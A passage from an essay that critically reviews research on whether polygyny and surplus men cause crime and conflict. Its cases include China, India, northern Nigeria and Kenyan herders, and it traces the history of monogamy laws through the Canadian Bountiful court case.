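The two trends could easily be unrelated, since China was also becoming richer, more urban and more unequal. Lena Edlund and colleagues therefore compared provinces that had introduced the policy in different years. Allowing for economic and demographic differences, they found that each increase of 0.01 in the sex ratio went with 3 per cent more property and violent crime. The increase in crime seemed to come from the number of unmarried men rather than the number of men overall.

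They then used the year each province introduced the policy as an instrument, meaning something that changes the sex ratio but should have no other connection with crime. They predicted each province's sex ratio from that year and found that higher predicted ratios still went with more crime. This is a good way to avoid confusing the effect of the sex ratio with that of, say, rapid economic growth, provided that provinces didn't time the policy according to local conditions that also affected crime. The method also assumes that the policy affected crime only through the sex ratio, which is doubtful because the policy also gave children fewer siblings and made whole generations smaller.

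The estimate explains only a small part of the rise in crime in China. If crime rises by 3 per cent for each increase of 0.01 in the sex ratio, the actual increase of 0.042 would mean about 13 per cent more crime. Crime nearly doubled, so roughly seven-eighths of the rise must have had other causes.

Even so, 13 per cent is more than one would expect from the studies of individuals. If every woman married one man, the share of men without a wife would have risen from 5.0 to 8.7 per cent. If single men commit twice as many crimes as married men, the additional bachelors would have raised crime per man by about 3.5 per cent, and the larger number of men would have added less than 2 per cent. Together these effects would explain about 5 of the 13 per cent. If the Chinese estimate is right, either men who can't find wives commit far more crime than other bachelors, or the shortage of women also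 changes how other men behave.

Cameron, Meng and Zhang (2019), in *China's Sex Ratio and Crime*, looked for such changes in surveys and experiments with prison inmates and similar men outside prison. Men who had faced higher sex ratios were more willing to take risks and less patient, as Henrich and colleagues would predict. These traits explained some of the rise in crime, but the main cause was that men needed money to look like good husbands, and some committed crimes to get it.

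Both explanations involve competition for wives, but they have different implications. If the shortage of women makes men reckless, it should increase pointless fights as well as theft. If men steal because marriage is expensive, cheaper weddings and housing could reduce crime even with the same number of bachelors.

In India, Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera found that districts with more men per woman had higher murder rates, after controlling for many other differences. Henrich and colleagues report that moving from Uttar Pradesh's ratio of 1.12 to Kerala's 0.97 would halve the murder rate. That is nearly 5 per cent more murder for each increase of 0.01 in the ratio, somewhat more than the Chinese estimate for crime. The murder rate rose much faster than the number of men, so the average man must have been more likely to kill where women were scarce.

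The Indian comparison has no equivalent of China's staggered policy, so the cause is harder to establish. Where families value sons far above daughters, more girls die young or are never born. The same communities may expect men to defend their honour by force. In that case, sexist norms would cause both the shortage of women and the murders, and finding wives for the bachelors might do little to reduce the number of murders.

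### More violence where men are scarce

The American West seems to fit the same pattern as China. The historian David Courtwright attributes its violence mainly to the many single men who migrated there, and Henrich and colleagues note that crime fell in each region as the numbers of men and women evened out. But men who left home for a mining camp weren't typical bachelors, and courts and police arrived in these places at about the same time as women and families.

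Wider comparisons don't show a consistent pattern. *Too many men* (Schacht, Rauch and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2014) reviewed the research and found that some studies linked violence to a surplus of men and others to a shortage. *Marriage Markets and Male Mating Effort* (Schacht, Tharp and Smith, 2016) compared counties across the United States and found that violence and sexual crime were more common where men were scarcer, the opposite of what the Chinese and Indian results would suggest.

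*Sex ratios and gender norms* (Hagen and Scelza, 2024) gives a plausible reason for this. Members of the scarcer sex have more alternatives, so they can demand more from a partner. When women are scarce, a man who has a partner does well to keep her by being a reliable husband and father. When men are scarce, they can more easily leave one woman for another, so they may put more effort into pursuing women and competing with each other. Some shorebirds follow this pattern, with males more likely to do most of the parenting in species where they outnumber females.

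Men who outnumber women can also use force against them. Among common lizards, crab spiders and monk seals, males attack females more when males are more numerous. The evidence from monkeys and apes is weaker. Female chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda suffered more aggression when there were more males for each available female, but this may only be because there were more males to attack them, not because each male had become more aggressive. Studies of gorillas and baboons found no clear increase. Hagen and Scelza argue that men's response depends heavily on gender norms, including how freely women can choose or leave a husband.

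In the American counties, violence may itself cause the shortage of men, since murder and imprisonment remove young men from a community. Poverty and lost jobs could also drive men away and increase crime among those who stay. The county comparison is therefore no better than the Indian one at establishing a cause, and the Chinese study deserves more weight than either on that question. But the county comparison does show that the number of surplus men alone doesn't predict how violent a place will be.

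### Why a surplus of men is a poor substitute for polygyny

Henrich and colleagues use these studies because a surplus of men and polygyny can both leave men without wives. At China's 2004 sex ratio, 8.7 per cent of men would have no wife if every woman married. Polygyny would leave the same share of men without wives in a population with equal numbers of men and women if 8.7 per cent of men had two wives each.

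But unlike husbands in a polygynous society, husbands in China can't legally take more wives. Sex-ratio studies therefore provide little evidence about how much married men gain by outcompeting other men, and could understate the harm that polygyny does.

The evidence from China could also overstate the effect of polygyny on crime. Most bachelors in polygynous societies marry eventually. Many Chinese men born under the one-child policy could expect to stay single for life, because the generation behind them was smaller and had fewer women for them to marry, so they had less to lose by committing crimes.

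A shortage of women also affects their bargaining power differently under monogamy and polygyny. Under monogamy, even fairly prosperous men must compete for each bride, and she may be able to demand a peaceful and hard-working husband. Where a few men can marry many women, the shortage may not affect those men at all. Hagen and Scelza note that in species where a few males father most of the young, the sex ratio should have little effect on either sex's bargaining power. In a polygynous society, a poor man might gain little by becoming a better prospective husband if a woman's father can marry her to a rich man who already has three wives.

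## Are polygynous societies more violent?

Researchers can also compare polygynous and monogamous societies directly, instead of using places where men outnumber women as a proxy. Henrich and colleagues cite older studies which found that polygynous societies fought more wars, often to capture women, and had more crime, though they call the cross-cultural analyses of crime crude. More recent research compares countries, neighbouring peoples and individual villages. Comparisons between smaller groups generally provide better evidence, because two villages in northern Nigeria differ in fewer ways than Mali and Norway do.

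### Crime across countries

Henrich and colleagues made their own comparison of countries in two steps. Polygyny appears only in the first, the regressions linking Kanazawa and Still's polygyny scores to the share of men who were unmarried. The second step used that share to predict the rates of five crimes in the early 1990s, with the full set of controls from the first.

| Crime | Countries | Increase in crime for each extra percentage point of men unmarried | Variance explained without and with unmarried men |
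|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rape | 75 | 5.2% | 33% and 45% |
| Murder | 86 | 2.3% | 12% and 24% |
| Assault | 84 | 3.4% | about 17% and 22% |
| Theft | 86 | 3.3% | about 63% and 68% |
| Fraud | 83 | 5.1% | about 51% and 56% |

No other predictor mattered consistently for all five crimes, although the result for assault was only marginally significant.

Multiplying the two steps together gives a rough estimate of polygyny's possible effect. The share of men who are unmarried rises by 5 to 11 percentage points from the lowest polygyny score to the highest, which would mean 12 to 27 per cent more murder and 30 to 72 per cent more rape. The increase in murder is modest, given that some countries have more than ten times the murder rate of others.

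Even these figures depend on the assumption that men left unmarried because of polygyny are as dangerous as unmarried men in general. In the simplest regression, polygyny accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation between countries in the share of unmarried men. The link between unmarried men and crime could therefore come almost entirely from the variation that polygyny did not account for.

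Age distorts the first step and is also the most obvious alternative explanation for the second. Teenagers and men in their early twenties are more likely than older men to be single and to commit crimes, so a country with many of them could have more bachelors and more crime even if marriage had no effect on crime.

The result for fraud is also odd, because it is nearly as strong as the one for rape, but fraud isn't an obvious crime for a poor young man who wants a wife. In China, Edlund and colleagues found that a surplus of men did not increase white-collar crime. Police figures also depend on how many victims report crimes. The richer countries in these data recorded fewer murders but more theft and fraud, probably because their citizens report more of the crimes they suffer. Murder is the hardest of the five crimes to hide, and it rises least with the share of unmarried men.

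Barber compared polygyny with crime directly and found more murders and assaults in more polygynous countries, whatever their ratio of men to women. Henrich and colleagues cite this as support for their theory. But Barber also found less violent crime in countries with more men relative to women, which counts against it. They discount that finding partly because Barber controlled only for infant mortality, but the same objection applies to the finding about polygyny.

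### Civil war

In *Evolutionary psychological foundations of civil wars* (2009), Kanazawa made a much bolder claim, that polygyny may be "the first law of intergroup conflict". He argued that when a few men monopolise the women, the others become frustrated and fight. He expected this to cause civil wars but not wars between states, because states didn't exist when human psychology evolved. An analysis of wars from 1816 to 1980 supported both predictions.

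*Polygyny or Misogyny?* (Gleditsch, Wucherpfennig and colleagues, 2011) describes several faults in this analysis. The analysis reduced 164 years of war to a single figure for each country and apparently explained those figures with conditions measured near the end of the period, so some causes would have come after their effects. It also found that economic development made no difference to civil war, although other researchers have consistently found that it does.

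They also doubt the polygyny scores. Kanazawa took these from an encyclopedia of cultures that has no standard measure of how common polygyny is. For example, Kanazawa treated Kurds as polygynous and Turks as monogamous. The entry on Kurds says that few men can afford even two wives, and the entry on Turks doesn't mention polygyny. Henrich and colleagues also used Kanazawa's scores, so the same doubt applies to the first step of their crime analysis.

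Gleditsch and colleagues then ran their own test, using a database of ethnic groups' access to political power and involvement in civil conflict. In any given year, a polygynous group's odds of entering a conflict were about 1.2 times those of other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups shut out of government had about three times the odds of other groups, and groups that had recently lost power had about five times the odds.

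They call the effect of polygyny trivial, but their estimate is too imprecise to justify that. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than half to more than three times the odds. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with one as large as that of exclusion from government.

Gleditsch and colleagues found that the odds of an ethnic civil war breaking out were about 2.3 times as high in countries that allowed polygyny as in those that didn't. The link was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for women's political, economic and social rights, and countries with stronger rights had far fewer wars. They conclude that legal polygyny is at best a special case of wider discrimination against women. In their view, people who accept the subordination of women are also more willing to accept political violence.

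The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The data on women's rights begin in 1981, so adding them removed more than half of the observations. In the remaining years, the link between legal polygyny and war was too weak to be significant even before the analysis included women's rights. Controlling for women's rights also raises the kind of "bad controls" problem that Gaddy and colleagues described. Henrich and colleagues argue that competition for wives leads men to control women more tightly. If so, polygyny could cause war partly by weakening women's rights, and holding those rights constant would hide part of its effect.

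The evidence still weighs against Kanazawa's theory that frustrated bachelors start civil wars. If the theory is right, the risk should be higher for groups that practise polygyny, not just for states whose laws allow it. In a later conference paper, *Polygyny and conflict*, Gleditsch, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2023) used more detailed information on each group's practices. They found that polygynous groups' involvement in civil conflict depended on their power relations, especially on whether they were represented in government.

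Krieger and Renner suggest that civil war may be a poor test of the theory, because a man's frustration at having no wife is personal, and turning many such frustrations into a war takes organisation and a shared cause. They therefore studied smaller outbreaks of unrest in 41 African countries from 1990 to 2014, and found more violent and non-violent unrest at medium levels of polygyny. This only partly fits the theory, because if unrest came mainly from men without wives, it should have been greatest where polygyny was most common.

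### Raids between neighbours

For men who need wealth to marry, robbing another community is often safer than robbing their own. Koos and Neupert-Wentz (2020), in *Polygynous Neighbors, Excess Men, and Intergroup Conflict in Rural Africa*, argue that polygyny therefore leads poor men to raid neighbouring ethnic groups. They mapped polygyny and conflict across rural Africa and found strong support for the idea. According to Krieger and Renner's summary, conflict was more likely where polygynous and monogamous groups shared a border.

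Koos and Neupert-Wentz also looked for the grievance that is supposed to drive the raids. In Afrobarometer opinion surveys across African countries, young men from polygynous groups were more likely than those from monogamous groups to feel they were treated unequally, and they expressed more readiness to use violence.

This is useful evidence because most research on polygyny and conflict only assumes that the men are aggrieved. However, a young man may feel unfairly treated for other reasons, such as government neglect of his region or police harassment of his people. Exclusion from power predicted conflict far better than polygyny did in the analysis by Gleditsch and colleagues, and it could produce the same survey answers. Telling an interviewer that violence is sometimes justified is also very different from joining a raid.

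Ash (2022), in *Does polygyny cause intergroup conflict?*, reworked the analysis and questioned the result. Ash's replication files include code that recalculates and repositions the "buffers", the map zones used in the original analysis. Ash also tried counting people killed instead of violent events.

In their reply, *Theory as guide to the analysis of polygyny and conflict* (2023), Koos and Neupert-Wentz point out that some of Ash's tests support their original finding. They accept some of the changes as reasonable checks but object to others, especially the death counts. They argue that nobody had explained why polygyny should affect the number of deaths, and that such counts are often inaccurate.

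The measure of violence matters because a single massacre can kill more people than a hundred cattle thefts. Young men who want cattle for a wedding have good reason to avoid a battle, so polygyny could plausibly cause many raids but few deaths. That is a narrower claim than saying polygyny makes societies more violent. Frequent small raids may not do a society much lasting harm. This would fit a recent test, cited by Gaddy and colleagues, that found little support for the idea that polygyny gives way to monogamy because it destabilises societies.

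### Good harvests and Boko Haram

The most careful attempt to isolate a cause is a study of northern Nigeria, where the Islamist group Boko Haram has fought the government since 2009. In *The Brides of Boko Haram*, Rexer (2022) asks whether young men join the group because they can't afford to marry. A groom or his family there customarily pays wealth, called a bride price, to the bride's family.

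Comparing villages where wives are shared out equally with villages where they aren't would not settle the question, since the two kinds of village could differ in many other ways. Rexer instead looked for something that changes the marriage market by accident, and used the rain that fell when the women of a village were adolescents. The argument goes like this:

1. Good rains make a girl's family better off.
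2. The family has less need of a bride price, so it can wait and ask for more.
3. In a polygynous village, waiting is especially worthwhile because rich married men may also bid for her.
4. Bride prices rise, poorer young men can't pay, and more of the brides go to older and richer men.
5. Some of the young men who have lost out join Boko Haram, which has arranged cheap weddings for its members and abducted women and girls to be their wives.

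In a monogamous village, most rich older men are already married and can't compete for a bride. The older men who are still single tend to be men other families have passed over. A family that can be choosy therefore prefers a younger man, so good rains make marriage more equal, if they change it at all.

Rexer measured inequality in marriage with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every man in the village has the same number of wives and approaches 100 if one man has them all. Rexer's 2019 draft gives the following estimates for a one-standard-deviation rise in rainfall during the adolescence of a village's average woman. Except for wedding spending, each figure is the difference between the effect in polygynous villages and the effect in monogamous ones.

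| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---:|
| Inequality in number of wives (Gini) | 9.9 to 12.8 points higher |
| Share of men married | 9.4 to 14.2 percentage points lower |
| Wedding spending in polygynous villages | 70 to 90% higher |
| Deaths linked to Boko Haram | 10 to 15 more a year |

Wedding spending, which Rexer uses as a stand-in for bride price, did not change in monogamous villages. The figures imply that each additional point of marriage inequality causes about one more death a year (0.7 to 1.6 in the draft).

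The direction of the effect is surprising because good harvests usually reduce conflict by giving men a better alternative to fighting. It is also consistent with Tapsoba's finding that bad years make girls more likely to become the first or only wives of young men.

Rexer's estimate assumes that past rainfall affects violence differently in polygynous and monogamous villages only because it changes how wives are distributed. The estimates allow for current and recent rainfall, so they don't simply reflect the current year's harvest. They also hold up after controls for wealth inequality and the village's ethnic and religious make-up. Rain that fell before the women reached adolescence, when it shouldn't have affected their marriages, had little or no effect on conflict.

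But these checks don't rule out another way rain could lead to violence. In polygynous villages, girls marry later after good rains, so more are unmarried at any given time. Boko Haram abducts unmarried girls, so it might attack these villages more often because of the girls who live there, even if no local bachelors had joined the group. Rexer found more abductions in polygynous villages after good rains and interprets this as a sign that the group was finding wives for its recruits. The finding fits either account, because deaths are recorded where people die, not where the killers grew up.

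Even if the main explanation is right, the study doesn't compare polygyny with a ban on it. Rexer counted a village as polygynous if at least one man there had several wives, which was true of 61 per cent of villages. In the others, no man had a second wife at the time of the survey, but often nothing prevented men from taking one. Of 95 Nigerian ethnic groups for which there are historical records, only two were strictly monogamous.

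### Bride price and cattle raids

All 95 of those groups also had some form of bride price. Polygyny and bride price occur together so often that the effects of one could easily be attributed to the other. For example, a man who needs forty cattle to marry has a reason to steal them whether or not other men have more than one wife.

The Gusii of Kenya are a rare case in which bride prices changed while polygyny remained. Henrich and colleagues report that these prices, paid in cattle, rose until the government forced them down, then rose again, reaching their highest level in nearly 50 years in 1936 and 1937. Many young men who couldn't pay turned to cattle raiding and rape. After a group of young men seized and raped several women at a market, prices came down, and rape became less common until prices rose again in 1950.

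This is a single case, and colonial records of rape are unlikely to be complete. Still, violence twice rose with the price of a wife among the same people under the same marriage rules, so a fixed difference between the Gusii and their neighbours can't explain the increases. Polygyny probably contributed too, because many fathers tried to marry their daughters to older, wealthy men, who could take another wife.

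The Kuria of Tanzania are a less reliable example. A family receives cattle when a daughter marries and can use them to pay for a son's bride, so a young man without sisters is at a disadvantage. Henrich and colleagues report that Kuria men without sisters are much more likely to raid cattle. Glowacki and Wrangham, in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, report the opposite, citing Fleisher and Holloway's study of the Kuria, *The problem with boys* (2004), as evidence that men with more older sisters raided more. Until somebody resolves this contradiction, the Kuria can't count as clear support for the theory.

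Glowacki and Wrangham themselves studied the Nyangatom, about 30,000 herders who live along the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan. A Nyangatom groom's family gives at least 30 cattle for a marriage, and sometimes as many as 100. Men raid neighbouring peoples for livestock, usually in small parties that try to steal the animals unseen. In the study period, 91 younger men went on an average of nearly three such raids each. Twelve went on none, and five went on more than ten.

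These younger men didn't gain wives by raiding, at least not quickly. Those who raided more had no more wives or children than others their age. In two-thirds of a sample of 36 raids, all the captured animals went to the raider's father or the father's male relatives. In return, the raider gained a claim on their herds that he could use later. But among 29 elders, the 11 whom others remembered as prolific raiders had more wives and children than the rest.

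Comparing elders probably overstates the rewards of raiding, since it leaves out the men who died on raids. An elder with many wives and sons may also have a better reputation as a warrior than he earned. Still, because the rewards come late, raiding does little to help a poor young man marry for the first time.

The raiders could also expect to marry, since nearly all Nyangatom men do so by their mid-thirties. This is consistent with Gaddy and colleagues' doubts about large numbers of lifelong bachelors. Having few sisters or many brothers made no difference to how often a man raided. Among raiders, men whose fathers had more wives went on more raids. Glowacki and Wrangham suggest that the sons' captured cattle may have paid for some of those wives, in which case the fathers received much of the reward for the risks their sons took.

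The Nyangatom therefore fit the reward gradient better than exclusion. Relatives provide nearly all the cattle for a man's first marriage but are reluctant to help with a second, so a man who wants several wives needs his own herd or strong claims on other people's. If the Nyangatom kept bride price but allowed only one wife, most men could still rely on their families, and capturing cattle would not get them more wives. They might still raid for food, status or revenge.

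Bride price and polygyny also reinforce each other. Under monogamy, if there are as many women as men, a price that many men can't afford leaves some daughters unmarried, which gives their fathers a reason to lower it. Under polygyny, fathers can wait for a rich married man instead, so the price can stay high. Poorer men then have to find the cattle to pay it or wait to marry.

Comparisons of countries haven't separated the effects of polygyny from those of bride price. Krieger and Renner describe a study by Cook and Thies that found no link between rising bride prices and political violence, but they object that the data on bride prices are scarce and don't change over time. Hudson and Hodgson found more terrorism where it was harder for men to marry, but they combined polygyny, bride price and a surplus of men into one measure, so their result can't show which of the three matters.

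### Weak states and earlier wars

A government that can't enforce its marriage law in a remote district probably can't stop cattle raids there either. Polygyny may therefore be correlated with violence simply because both persist where the state is weak. Krieger and Renner cite data showing that at least a minority practises polygyny in 89 countries, including some where it is illegal but the courts ignore it. In such countries, the rate of polygyny partly reflects how well the state enforces its laws.

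According to Glowacki and Wrangham, the Nyangatom live in one of the few regions where warfare continues largely free of state or commercial interests. Automatic weapons arrived there in the late 1980s. Effective policing might end most of the raids even if marriage customs stayed the same.

The usual controls, income per head and democracy, do little about this problem because they describe a whole country, while a capital may have courts and police that a border district lacks. The studies of Boko Haram and the Gusii are more convincing because they rely on changes over time. Rainfall in a given year does not depend on the strength of the state, and the same colonial government ruled the Gusii when bride prices were high and when they were low. Even so, a village beyond the reach of the police may react differently to a good harvest, for example because its new wealth attracts armed men.

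Polygyny and violence may also share a much older cause, the slave trades. *Slave-Raiding, Solidarity and Status in Africa* describes how these trades made raiding more profitable and societies more militarised. The transatlantic trade took mostly young men, which left a surplus of women and encouraged polygyny. A region that suffered heavily could have inherited both many polygynous marriages and a tradition of armed raiding, without either causing the other. The essay, however, treats conflict between groups as one result of polygyny.

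War can also cause polygyny directly. Gleditsch and colleagues cite a review by Goldstein of several studies in which polygyny was more common where many people died in war. Widows often married men who already had wives, in many cases their dead husband's brother. If fighting kills 15 per cent of men before they marry, and the numbers of men and women are otherwise equal, there are about 1.18 women for each surviving man. By the earlier formula, about 12 per cent of the survivors could have an average of 2.5 wives each without leaving any man single. Such a society would be both violent and polygynous, though none of its men would be fighting for lack of a wife.

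## How did monogamy become law, and did the laws change behaviour?

According to Scheidel, heavy losses in the Peloponnesian War led Athens to relax its law of monogamy and temporarily authorise bigamy in the late fifth century BCE. This was remarkable because Greeks usually regarded polygamy as a barbarian custom or a mark of tyranny.

Monogamy passed from Greek and Roman law to the Christian Church, from the Church to European states, and from Europe to most of the world. But marriage laws didn't always change how people lived. Some men kept slaves or concubines instead of additional wives, and others ignored the law.

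### Greece, Rome and a possible older custom

Powerful men in Homer's epics have several women, but by the time Greek historical records begin, a man could have only one wife. Inheritance law supported the limit. The classicist Susan Lape, whom Scheidel quotes, argues that Solon's laws in early sixth-century Athens made concubines less useful to rich men, because concubines' children could no longer become legitimate heirs.

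Rome has no known polygamous past. Historians disagree about whether a Roman husband could keep a concubine as well as a wife. The emperor Justinian claimed in the sixth century CE that ancient law forbade it, but by then Christianity had influenced Roman law for centuries.

Scheidel argues that slavery allowed the rule of one wife to coexist with great inequality. Slave women in Greece and Rome almost always came from outside the citizen community. A rich man who kept ten of them therefore took no potential wives from poorer citizens, although the slave trade took women from men elsewhere. Among citizens, the law may have left fewer men without wives but done little to reduce the greater sexual access that came with wealth.

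Monogamy may be much older than these laws. In *Reconstructing the History of Marriage Strategies in Indo-European–Speaking Societies*, Fortunato (2011) tried to work out whether the ancestors of Greeks, Romans, Indians and many other peoples were monogamous or polygynous. The study covered 27 societies, of which the Ethnographic Atlas lists 18 as monogamous and nine as polygynous. Fortunato placed them on 750 possible family trees, which other researchers had built by comparing the basic vocabulary of the societies' languages. Fortunato then used a statistical model to estimate how readily societies switched between the two systems and which system each ancestor probably had.

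The analysis suggested that speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the lost language from which the others descend, were probably monogamous. Scholars disagree about whether its descendants began to spread between 7000 and 6000 BCE or after 4000 BCE, but either date would make monogamy thousands of years older than Solon's laws.

The method assumes that societies mostly inherit their customs from their ancestors. But the medieval Church spread monogamy to Germans, Slavs and others, who belong to different branches of the tree. If this is why their descendants are monogamous, the model could wrongly infer that they inherited monogamy from an ancient common ancestor. Fortunato cites simulations in which such methods outperformed the alternatives even when societies borrowed a good deal from each other, but one powerful institution spreading a custom to several branches is an unusually difficult case.

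The reconstruction also describes the usual form of the family, not the law. Proto-Indo-European speakers may have been monogamous simply because few men could support a second wife. The reconstruction is evidence against the idea that Greece invented monogamy, but it doesn't show that anybody enforced monogamy earlier.

### The medieval Church

Early Christianity was probably monogamous because it developed in the Roman world. Scheidel points out that the Gospels reject polygamy only by implication, and that Augustine, in the early fifth century, called monogamy a "Roman custom". In 393 a Roman law explicitly forbade Jews to enter polygamous marriages. Around the year 1000, a synod under Gershom ben Judah banned polygamy among the Ashkenazi Jews of Europe.

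As Christianity spread north and east, the Church tried to suppress polygamy among Germans and Slavs. It also fought divorce and concubinage among the nobility, which let powerful men evade monogamy.

Henrich gives this campaign a central place in his 2020 book *The WEIRDest People in the World*. He argues that from the fourth century onwards, the Western Church broke up Europe's clans and extended families through what he calls its Marriage and Family Programme. Much of the programme restricted marriage between relatives. In 305 a synod forbade widowers to marry their dead wife's sister. Pope Gregory I prohibited marriage between first cousins in a letter of 600, and in 874 a council banned marriage between third cousins and barred the children of such marriages from succession.

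These decrees show what Church leaders wanted, but not whether they changed behaviour. Passmore and Watts point out in *WEIRD People and The Western Church* that the Church may have been formalising changes that had already begun. Too few records of ordinary families survive from before the campaign to settle the matter, but those that do suggest that some of what the Church demanded, including monogamy, was already common.

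Henrich also relies on a statistical comparison of modern countries, which found that kin-based institutions were weaker where the Western Church had been influential for longer. Passmore and Watts object that this measure of influence counts only the years in which a country's leaders enforced the Church's marriage rules. Leaders may have been more willing to enforce those rules where kinship ties were already loose.

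Passmore and Watts also allowed for the shared ancestry of countries such as Norway and Denmark, which don't provide independent evidence. When they repeated the original analysis, each additional century under the Western Church was associated with a fall of 0.23 standard deviations in the strength of kin-based institutions. When they added a family tree of languages to the model, the fall was only 0.06, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.10. Over a thousand years, the fall would be 0.6 standard deviations instead of 2.3.

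Even by the smaller estimate, the Church had some influence on kinship as a whole, but the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the ban on second wives. The Church probably did more to close loopholes in monogamy and spread it to new peoples than to create it.

### The campaign against Mormon polygyny

The United States is the clearest case of a government forcing monogamy on people who openly rejected it. Mormon leaders in Utah publicly defended polygyny from 1852. Sigman (2006) describes how the practice became a national political issue in *Everything Lawyers Know About Polygamy is Wrong*. In its 1856 platform, the Republican Party called polygamy and slavery the "twin relics of barbarism".

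The Morrill Act of 1862 made bigamy a crime in the territories and limited how much property a church there could own. It achieved little at first, because plural marriages took place in private and were hard to prove, and Mormon juries were unlikely to convict. The Poland Act of 1874 gave federal courts control of these trials.

George Reynolds, a secretary to the Church's leaders, then became the defendant in a test case. He argued that the constitutional right to practise his religion protected his second marriage. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Reynolds v. United States*, a case from its 1878 term. It held that Congress could not regulate religious belief but could punish actions, and it called polygamy "odious".

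The Edmunds Act of 1882 let courts convict a man for living with more than one woman as his wives, without proof of a second wedding. Courts sent more than a thousand men to prison. The Act also barred polygamists from voting, serving on juries and holding public office.

Earlier laws had targeted individual husbands, but the Edmunds–Tucker Act of 1887 dissolved the Mormon Church as a legal corporation and allowed the government to seize much of its property. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in May 1890. That September the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members to obey the marriage law. The Church renounced plural marriage more forcefully in 1904.

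Among Utah men, polygyny and the reproductive advantage that went with it both fell sharply over this period. The prosecutions and seizures probably explain much of this, because the religious community gave up a practice it considered sacred just as the pressure peaked, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the first statute wasn't enough by itself. The renunciation came nearly three decades later, and only after the government had imprisoned husbands, taken away their political rights and threatened the church that approved their marriages.

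Even then, some believers broke away and continued to practise polygyny. Arizona authorities raided one such community, Short Creek, in 1953. Sigman argues that American policy has focused on imagined harms and neglected real ones, including harm to adolescent girls and boys in these communities. Sigman also argues that governments should decriminalise polygamy. The suppression of Mormon polygyny shows that force can change behaviour, but not that the benefits outweighed the harms.

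### Modern bans, missions and schools

Other countries began to adopt monogamy during the American campaign. Japan's penal code of 1880 ended the legal recognition of concubines as family members, and its civil code of 1898 forbade bigamy. Scheidel also lists bans in Turkey in 1926, Thailand in 1935 and Tunisia in 1956.

The People's Republic of China outlawed bigamy and concubinage in its Marriage Law of 1950, although Scheidel dates the ban to 1953, as do Henrich and colleagues. The government ran a national campaign to enforce the law in 1953, which may explain the later date. Nepal's 1963 ban still let a man take a second wife in some cases, such as when his first wife had an incurable mental illness or had no living child after ten years of marriage.

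Henrich and colleagues also list India's ban of 1955, without mentioning that it applied to Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs but not to Muslim men, who could still have up to four wives. The civil code of Uttarakhand state, in force since January 2025, extends the ban to Muslims, and Assam's state legislature passed its own ban that November. Both laws exempt many tribal communities.

In much of Africa, missionaries promoted monogamy long before independent governments passed laws. In *African Polygamy*, Fenske (2012) studied this influence using surveys of 494,157 women in 34 countries between 1986 and 2009. Women who lived closer to the site of a Catholic mission from 1924 were less likely to be in polygynous marriages, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation of distance. The same pattern for Protestant missions disappeared when Fenske compared women within the same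 country.

Schools also seem to have reduced polygyny, but only in colonial times. Districts of French West Africa that had more teachers per person between 1910 and 1928 have slightly less polygyny today. Fenske found no fall in polygyny when Nigeria expanded its primary schools between 1976 and 1981, or when Zimbabwe opened secondary education to more Black students after 1980. *African polygamy* (2015), a later article by Fenske, reports the same for Sierra Leone and Kenya.

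Missionaries ran many of the colonial schools and cared deeply about Christian marriage, so what they taught may have mattered more than schooling itself. The evidence on modern schools is stronger, because the reforms reached some women and not others for reasons that had little to do with marriage. Missionaries, by contrast, chose where to settle and could have picked places where polygyny was already rare. But Fenske found that polygynous peoples had, if anything, received more missions for the size of their territory.

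### Henrich's evidence in a Canadian court

Canada made polygamy a crime in 1890, the year the Mormon Church renounced it. A breakaway Mormon community nevertheless practised polygyny at Bountiful, British Columbia, from the 1940s. An attempt to charge two men from Bountiful failed in 2009. The province then asked the B.C. Supreme Court whether the ban was compatible with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, as Lawson Lundell's *B.C. Supreme Court Upholds Anti-Polygamy Law* explains.

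Chief Justice Robert Bauman upheld Canada's ban on polygamy in November 2011, except where it would allow the prosecution of children. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Reference re* (2011) treats the case as essentially a question of harm. The province had conceded that the ban could not survive without evidence of harm. But it only had to show that Parliament had good reason to fear that polygamy would cause harm in Canada, not prove that it would.

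Henrich gave expert evidence for the province and predicted the harms that polygyny would cause according to his theory. These harms would matter for the whole country only if polygyny became reasonably common. Bauman thought this could happen, partly because of what had happened in France.

France admitted polygynous families after the Second World War because it needed workers. By the 1990s, more than 200,000 people there lived in such families, many of them in poor suburbs of Paris. Bauman inferred that if a rich country legally tolerated polygyny, a non-trivial amount could occur there too, and that polygyny might become common enough in some communities to have the effects Henrich predicted.

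Polygyny might have increased competition for wives in particular immigrant communities in France, but hardly in the country as a whole. If the average polygynous family consisted of a husband, two wives and five children, the 200,000 people in the French figure would make up 25,000 families, with 25,000 more wives than husbands. France had about 22 million males aged 15 or over, so there was roughly one additional wife for every 900 of them. Many of these wives had also married abroad, so they had never been available to bachelors in France.

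The main methodological criticism in court was that nearly all the research on polygyny came from Africa and the Middle East. The amicus, a lawyer appointed to argue against the ban, warned against applying this research to North America. Nicholas Bala, a law professor whose report supported the ban, accepted that no sound empirical research had established that polygamy was harmful in Canada. He relied instead on foreign studies, which he said were consistent with first-hand accounts from Canadian communities.

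Shoshana Grossbard, an economist who also supported the ban, acknowledged that nobody had proved that polygamy caused the problems that accompany it, such as early marriage and the seclusion of women. She argued that there were too many problems for all of them to be coincidental. But if these customs tend to occur in the same societies, they may share one cause, and their number then adds little to the evidence. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2011) called the alleged "at large" and "marketplace" harms specious.

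The evidence about unmarried men was more convincing for closed religious communities than for the country as a whole. Rose McDermott testified that such communities may have to expel at least half of their boys so that the remaining men can have several wives. These "lost boys" leave with little education and few contacts. A small sect whose leaders arrange marriages can run out of wives, but this doesn't show that polygyny would leave many men unmarried in a large, open society. The census study by Gaddy and colleagues, which found no general link between polygyny and bachelorhood, appeared only in 2025.

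Critics also object to how the court weighed different kinds of evidence. The law professor Angela Campbell had interviewed 22 women who lived or had lived in Bountiful, and many described their lives much more positively than the other experts did. Lawyers defending the ban challenged her expertise at length, and Bauman gave her interviews little weight. Nobody challenged Henrich's expertise, although he had not published research on polygamy before the province hired him. Campbell's interviews can't show how common abuse is, especially if unhappy women were less free to speak, but they do describe life in Bountiful, which comparisons between countries can't do.

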